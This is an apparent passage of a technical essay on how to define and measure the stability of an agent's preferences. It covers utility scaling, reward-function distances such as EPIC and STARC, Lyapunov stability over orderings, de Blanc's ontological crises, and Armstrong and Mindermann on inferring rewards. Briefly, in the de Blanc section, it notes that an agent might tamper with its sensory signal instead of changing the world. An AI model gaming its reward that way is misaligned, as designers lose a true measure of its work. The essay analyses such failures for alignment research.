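| The robot earns a bonus on entering a room and repays it on leaving | reward function | ordering, policy |
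| Two artificial neurons trade places, along with their connections | weights | everything else |

A tiny change in utility can also change behaviour completely. If chess has a utility of 0.500 and checkers 0.499, raising the utility of checkers by 0.002 makes the robot switch from chess to checkers.

### Drift that changes nothing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a utility function that only ranks outcomes, like von Weizsäcker's, an ordinal representation. Preferences between lotteries contain more information than a ranking. Suppose chess has a utility of 1, checkers 0.6 and go 0. The robot is then indifferent between checkers for certain and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of chess and a 40 per cent chance of go. Adding 5 to every utility, or doubling them all, preserves this indifference. For any positive a and any b, u and au + b represent the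 same preferences.

Suppose a law of motion leaves b wherever a disturbance puts it. The linear test then gives a zero eigenvalue, but this does not show that the robot's preferences are neutrally stable. Since b is not part of those preferences, the neutral stability is an artefact of the description.

The scale a can mislead in the same way. Under u′ = −0.1u, checkers stays 60 per cent of the way from go to chess, and the robot makes the same choices at every finite time. But total indifference looks asymptotically stable, because all utilities shrink towards zero.

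We could remove both artefacts by always setting the worst utility to 0 and the best to 1. This is safe only if the law of motion, like the preferences, does not depend on the scale. Let u* be a target utility function and let u′ = −0.1(u − u*), with all utilities measured from their average. A robot that starts at −u* reverses the target's ranking for 6.9 time units, is indifferent to everything for an instant, and agrees with the target from then on. A robot that starts at −3u* has the same initial preferences but takes 13.9 time units to switch. The preferences alone are therefore not a complete state, because a larger scale delays the switch.

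### Counting reversed pairs

For a finite list of options, a simple distance between two orderings is the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs they rank in opposite ways. The table starts from chess > checkers > go.

| New ordering | Reversed pairs | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| checkers > chess > go | chess and checkers | 1 |
| chess > go > checkers | checkers and go | 1 |
| checkers > go > chess | chess and checkers, chess and go | 2 |
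| go > chess > checkers | chess and go, checkers and go | 2 |
| go > checkers > chess | all three | 3 |

Swapping chess and checkers in the robot's ranking changes what it plays every day, while swapping checkers and go matters only when chess is unavailable, yet each swap counts as 1. The count also doesn't reflect how strong the preferences are, so reversing two games the robot likes almost equally counts as much as reversing its favourite and one it can't stand.

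With a continuum of options, counting reversed pairs doesn't work because even a slight change can reverse infinitely many. For example, the robot that most wants to spend a share w of its time on chess ranks other shares by how close they are to w. When w moves from 0.5 to 0.51, the robot goes from preferring 0.3 over 0.705 to preferring 0.705 over 0.3, and infinitely many other pairs reverse too. But it still prefers 0.3 to 0.725, and every reversed pair is within about 0.02 of a pair whose ranking stays the same.

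### Neighbourhoods from economics

Economists define closeness between preferences by treating each preference as the set of all pairs (x, y) in which x is at least as good as y. Two preferences are close if every pair in either set lies close to some pair in the other. *Final Topology for Preference Spaces* (2020) traces the idea to Gérard Debreu, who worked with compact sets of options. Hildenbrand generalised it, and Kannai studied the case in which people prefer more of every good.

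The result is the topology of closed convergence. A topology determines which sets count as neighbourhoods of a state, without necessarily assigning distances. The main reason for choosing this one, according to *Preference Identification* (2018), is that agents with similar preferences should make similar choices. Economists still use it, for example in *Continuity of equilibria in spaces of Bochner and Gel'fand economies* (2026).

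Many distances can generate the same neighbourhoods. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) fixes one of them to discuss how fast estimates converge. Choosing another of them would leave the limits unchanged but could change the rates.

One odd consequence of closed convergence is that rapidly fluctuating preferences can converge to total indifference. Suppose an agent's liking for coffee rises and falls with every extra milligram of sugar. Any two amounts of sugar then lie within about a milligram of two amounts that the agent ranks the other way, so by this standard the agent is close to one that doesn't care about sugar at all. The narrower the ups and downs, the closer it gets. Economists often exclude such limits by considering only locally strict preferences, which have a strictly ranked pair arbitrarily close to every pair in the set.

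*Recovering utility* (2023) uses this topology alongside one for utility functions, in which functions are close if their values are close throughout any compact set of options. The two topologies can give different results for the same process. Under u′ = −0.1u, for example, the utility functions converge to total indifference but the preferences do not.

### Distances between reward functions

Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning need to know how far a learned reward function is from the intended one. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It is a pseudometric, so two different reward functions can be at distance zero from each other. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this is an advantage when functions that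 assign different rewards lead to the same optimal policies.

EPIC is unaffected by three kinds of difference between reward functions: multiplication by a positive number, an added constant, and potential shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. The room bonus in the table of changes is an example. Over an endless run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which the agent cannot influence.

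EPIC compares two reward functions by first subtracting certain averages from each, which gives the same form to all reward functions that differ only by shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the results over a chosen set of transitions, weighted by a coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for exact opposition.

Gleave and colleagues consider a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, and then goes to C, the state the user likes least. Suppose the user's rewards for entering A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the agent's are 1, 0 and 0.5. With equal coverage, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. If the user's rewards for B and C are instead 0.01 and 0, and the agent swaps them, the distance is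 only 0.009. If the coverage distribution leaves out C, the distance is zero, even though the agent still reverses B and C.

EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions, so it can detect a difference between reward functions that will matter only after a move to a new environment. But it also counts differences that never matter. For example, if every action leads to a random state, all policies earn the same, yet two reward functions can still be at distance 1. Computing EPIC exactly requires the reward for every transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

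Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take the environment into account. They start from a problem with ordinary Euclidean distance. It puts R far from 1,000R, although both rank all policies the same way, and it puts 0.001R close to −0.001R, although they rank policies in opposite orders. Like EPIC, a STARC distance ignores scaling and shaping, but it also ignores how a reward is divided among the possible results of an action. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 are equivalent to rewards of 2 and 0, because the average is the same.

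The STARC distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way in the given environment. The same two functions may have a nonzero distance in an environment with different transition probabilities, so a change in the environment can look like a change in preference.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. They measured regret, the loss from optimising one function when the other is correct. A STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. They also proved that all distances that bound worst-case regret from above and below agree up to constant factors.

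For a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, this theorem implies that if one such distance shrinks like e^(−kt), any other shrinks at the same rate k, though perhaps from a different starting size. The rate at which a displaced reward function returns therefore does not depend on which of these distances is used.

### Preferences on a sphere

To compute a STARC distance, one first removes the differences between reward functions that don't affect the ranking of policies, then divides each function by its size. Every reward function then has size 1 and lies on the surface of a sphere, except total indifference, which is a separate point at the centre. *Spherical Preferences* (2019) finds the same shape for a family of preferences in economics once total indifference is left out.

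For lotteries over three outcomes, the sphere is a circle. Three utilities minus an arbitrary constant leave a direction in a plane, and the length of the arrow is the arbitrary scale. Going round the circle, the robot passes through the six strict orderings:

chess > checkers > go, checkers > chess > go, checkers > go > chess, go > checkers > chess, go > chess > checkers, chess > go > checkers, and back to the start.

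Neighbouring orderings differ by one reversed pair, and at the border between them that pair is tied. The Kendall tau distance between two orderings is the number of borders crossed on the shorter route from one to the other.

Under the law θ′ = 1 − cos θ, every state on a circle returns to the equilibrium, but not always directly. If the equilibrium lies inside the arc for chess > checkers > go, a small push in the direction of motion sends the robot through all five other orderings, including the complete reversal, before its old preferences return.

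The shape of the space also limits what any restoring force can do. If an equilibrium is asymptotically stable, the motion shrinks its basin of attraction to a point. A sphere cannot shrink to a point within itself without tearing, so under a smooth law in continuous time, no asymptotically stable preference on the sphere can attract every other preference. This limit does not apply to the pull towards u*, because the robot that starts at −u* leaves the sphere when it passes through total indifference.

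### What each notion requires

| Notion | What it requires besides a law of motion |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | nothing |
| Lyapunov, asymptotic and neutral stability | neighbourhoods |
| Basin of attraction | neighbourhoods, and a measure to give its size |
| Rate of return | a distance |
| Restoring force | a reference and a meaning for "towards" |
| Structural stability | a definition of nearby laws |

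To find an equilibrium, we only need to know whether the next state is the same as the present one. Whether a state is an equilibrium doesn't depend on how we label the states, but it does depend on which descriptions we count as the same state. If a utility function keeps doubling, the function changes but the preferences it represents don't, so the preferences are at an equilibrium.

Lyapunov and asymptotic stability survive any continuous and reversible change of coordinates, because such a change preserves neighbourhoods. Rates of return don't. Consider the laws x′ = −x and y′ = −y³. Under the law for x, displacements halve every 0.69 time units. Under the law for y, each halving takes four times as long as the one before. But we can turn one law into the other. For x between −1 and 1, let

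y = ±1/√(−2 ln|x|),

with the same sign as x, and let y = 0 when x = 0. This function is continuous and reversible. Since x shrinks like e^(−t), the quantity −ln|x| grows by 1 per time unit. It equals 1/(2y²), which also grows by 1 per time unit when y′ = −y³. So if x follows its law, y follows the other.

| Time units | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.0000045 | 0.20 |
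| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.07 |

If two researchers measured the same taste, one on each scale, they would agree that it returns after a disturbance. The researcher using x would call the recovery practically complete after ten time units, while the one using y would find more than two-fifths of the displacement remaining. To settle the disagreement, they would need a reason to prefer one distance, such as the regret a displacement causes.

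A basin has a size only relative to a measure, which assigns a size or a probability to each set of states. Suppose the robot returns to its usual w from any starting value above 0.3. Its basin covers 70 per cent of the possible values if we count all values of w equally, and 91 per cent if we count all values of w² equally. Paul Christiano's claim that corrigible agents have a broad basin of attraction therefore depends on how likely training is to produce each starting state, and the agent's law of motion does not determine those probabilities.

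Structural stability depends on which changes to a law count as small. Adding 0.01x to the law for x gives x′ = −0.99x, and every displaced state still returns. Adding 0.01y to the law for y gives y′ = −y³ + 0.01y, which makes the equilibrium at 0 unstable and creates new ones at −0.1 and 0.1. The two laws are the same system in different coordinates, but adding 0.01y to the law for y corresponds to adding −0.02x·ln|x| to the law for x. That term has small values near zero, but its slope grows without limit there, so the usual definition doesn't count it as a small change.

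### When every ordering is its own neighbourhood

With finitely many options there are finitely many orderings, and if we measure distance by the number of reversed pairs, any two different orderings are at least 1 apart. A ball of radius 1/2 around an ordering therefore contains only that ordering. To show that an equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, we can choose δ = 1/2 for every ε, because the only state within δ of the equilibrium is the equilibrium itself, which doesn't move. It also trivially converges to itself, so every equilibrium is asymptotically stable, whatever law governs how the preferences change.

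An ordering can meet the formal definition of asymptotic stability whether the robot repairs faults, keeps them or makes them worse. For example, the reference ordering chess > checkers > go is asymptotically stable under each of three laws. A repairing law undoes one reversed pair per step. An inert law changes nothing. A worsening law leaves the reference alone but moves any other ordering one pair further from it per step, until all three pairs are reversed. Suppose a fault swaps chess and checkers. The robot recovers after one step under the repairing law, keeps the swap forever under the inert law, and reaches the complete reversal after two steps under the worsening law.

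Asymptotic stability is just as uninformative at the opposite extreme, where the only neighbourhood of a state is the whole space. No path can leave that neighbourhood, and every path counts as converging to every state, so every state is again asymptotically stable.

We can avoid this by specifying a fixed disturbance instead of considering ever smaller ones. For orderings, we might ask whether the robot returns to its original ordering after any single swap, and then after any two. It does so only under the repairing law. We could also look for utilities that underlie the ordering, since two options with close utilities could easily swap.

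### What order alone can do

Some conclusions need neither distances nor neighbourhoods. If we can rank the preference states so that every change moves to a strictly lower one, the agent can never return to a state it has left. It must also eventually stop changing if there are finitely many states, but not necessarily if there are infinitely many. Von Weizsäcker's quasi-utility function, which ranks baskets of goods, excludes cycles in this way. But the worsening law has such a ranking too, with the complete reversal at the bottom, so the ranking proves only that the robot stops somewhere, not that it returns to its original preferences.

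In *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) ask how little structure a theory of Lyapunov stability needs. Their answer is a space of states, a notion of time, a partially ordered collection of values with a zero, and a distance that takes those values. The distance must be at least zero, and zero only between identical states, but it need not be a number.

Write |x| for the distance of x from the equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable if there is a function α such that |x(t)| ≤ α(|x(0)|) for every start and every later time. Here α must preserve order, have an inverse that also does, and send zero to zero. A Lyapunov function V takes values in the same ordered collection, never rises along a path, and lies between a(|x|) and b(|x|) for two functions a and b of the same kind as α. Then

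a(|x(t)|) ≤ V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0)) ≤ b(|x(0)|),

and applying the inverse of a gives the bound on |x(t)|. This is the classical argument, and at no point does it add or divide anything.

Ames and colleagues give an example in which the distance between two sets is itself a set, containing everything that belongs to exactly one of them. They don't discuss preferences, but the idea suits orderings well. We can define the distance between two orderings as the set of pairs on which they disagree, and call one distance smaller than another if it is a subset of it. For a finite list of options, the permitted functions α can only exchange some pairs for others, so they never change the number of pairs in a set. Stability then requires that there are never more disagreements than the disturbance caused.

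The repairing and inert laws meet this condition, but the worsening law doesn't, because one reversed pair becomes three. The set-valued distance therefore separates cases that the ε-δ definition doesn't distinguish. Ames and colleagues define only Lyapunov stability, and to tell repair from inertia we must also check whether the set of disagreements becomes empty.

Their converse theorem constructs a Lyapunov function V for any stable equilibrium, provided that the values have least upper bounds. V(x) is the least upper bound of the distances along the path from x. For orderings, V(x) is the set of all pairs on which the robot disagrees with the reference now or later. This set can only lose members as time passes. Using sets makes many displacements incomparable. For example, a swap of chess and checkers is neither larger nor smaller than a swap of checkers and go.

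The framework also allows the distance from A to B to differ from the distance from B to A. This could suit a preference that is easy to acquire and hard to lose.

### When the agent's concepts change

So far the options have stayed the same while the agent's attitude to them changed, but an agent that learns may replace the options themselves. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent built on classical physics whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no well-defined atoms, in which case its utility function no longer applies to anything the agent believes in. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

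The old and new preferences now lie in different spaces, so we can't subtract one from the other or count reversed pairs. Even "unchanged" has no meaning until we can translate between the two spaces.

De Blanc proposes using the structure of the two models to construct a translation between them. Each model has a finite number of states and predicts what the agent will sense and how its actions will change the state. The translation φ gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old ones, and a second map goes in the other direction. An algorithm adjusts both maps until each model's predictions, once translated, match the other's as closely as possible. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns them.

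He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The corridor turns out to have five. The best translation found in ten runs sends each end to the matching end, so the agent still wants to stand on the far right.

Goals about the middle are less clear. The new middle location corresponds to the old second and third locations with a probability of 0.50 each. An agent that used to value only the second location would now give the new second location a utility of 1 and the middle one 0.5. We can't say whether this is the old preference or a slightly displaced one except by reference to the translation. De Blanc says that translating new states to old ones and back comes close to leaving everything in place, but the middle location returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28. His search also found several locally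 best translations, and an agent that used a different one could end up with different preferences.

One workaround is to define the agent's goal in terms of its sensory input, which keeps the same format whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world rather than the signal, and the agent might tamper with the signal instead of changing the world. The hedonistic agent has a similar weakness, since it changes its standard of success instead of becoming more successful.

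He also suggests that designers could list many possible models and translate the goal into each one before switching the agent on. Each model and its translated goal would then be part of one large state space, and changing models would be an ordinary move within it. This works only for models that somebody anticipated. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, too slow for large models, and limited to agents whose sensors and actions stay the same.

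A more modest reply is to compare preferences only where both models apply. Even after learning quantum physics, the agent can say whether it prefers a warm room to a cold one. We can ask whether its ranking of such everyday options has returned to what it was, and leave open what it wants where the old concepts don't apply.

### When behaviour fits any preference

Even with a fixed set of options and an agreed distance, we have to find out what the agent prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and tries to infer R from it.

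Without assumptions about the planner p, we can't infer an agent's reward function from its policy π, because some planner could produce π whatever the reward. A robot that always plays chess might love chess and plan well, hate chess and plan so badly that it always does what it hates most, or want nothing and just run a program.

The three explanations of the robot are about equally simple, so complexity can't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on its reward function yields the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three is about as simple as the policy, because a short piece of extra code constructs it from the policy. In general, reversing both the sign of the reward and the way the planner uses it leaves the behaviour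 unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The original and reversed reward functions are at an EPIC distance of 1, the largest possible.

They argue less formally that the explanation people would consider correct is more complicated than these, so simplicity would favour a wrong one. That explanation has to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number in someone's mind changes what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, which nobody has defined exactly.

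Stability is hard to judge from behaviour because a return to earlier behaviour need not reflect a return to earlier preferences. If a person drinks heavily for a month and then stops, their preferences may have changed and then changed back, or may have stayed the same while their self-control failed and recovered. Preferences and planning could even reverse together, so that the largest possible displacement of preferences would not change behaviour at all.

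Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that observers need normative assumptions (assumptions about what counts as a plausible preference or a mistake), which behaviour alone cannot supply. People often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The hope is that a few of them would allow data to settle the rest.

Behaviourists would deny that there is a problem, because they think preferences only summarise patterns of choice. On this view, the policy contains everything there is to know about an agent's preferences, and the drinker's preferences moved and returned because the drinking did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view as common among economists. Mentalists, who regard preferences as states of mind, object that people have preferences between things they can never choose, such as which lottery prize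 to win. Functionalists identify preferences by the part they play in producing behaviour. They can therefore use evidence from inside the agent, such as a program's code, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer never sees.

An observer may also be able to tell whether an agent's preferences returned without fully identifying them. If the planner stays the same throughout, we can describe the chess robot as a lover of chess that plans well or a hater of chess that plans perversely. Reversing the sign of every reward function preserves all EPIC and STARC distances, so both descriptions give the same answers about whether its preferences moved, how far, and whether they came back. The observer has to establish only that the planner didn't change and that the agent's behaviour depends on its rewards at all. This may be easy for a robot whose planning code is fixed, but for the drinker it is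 the point in dispute.
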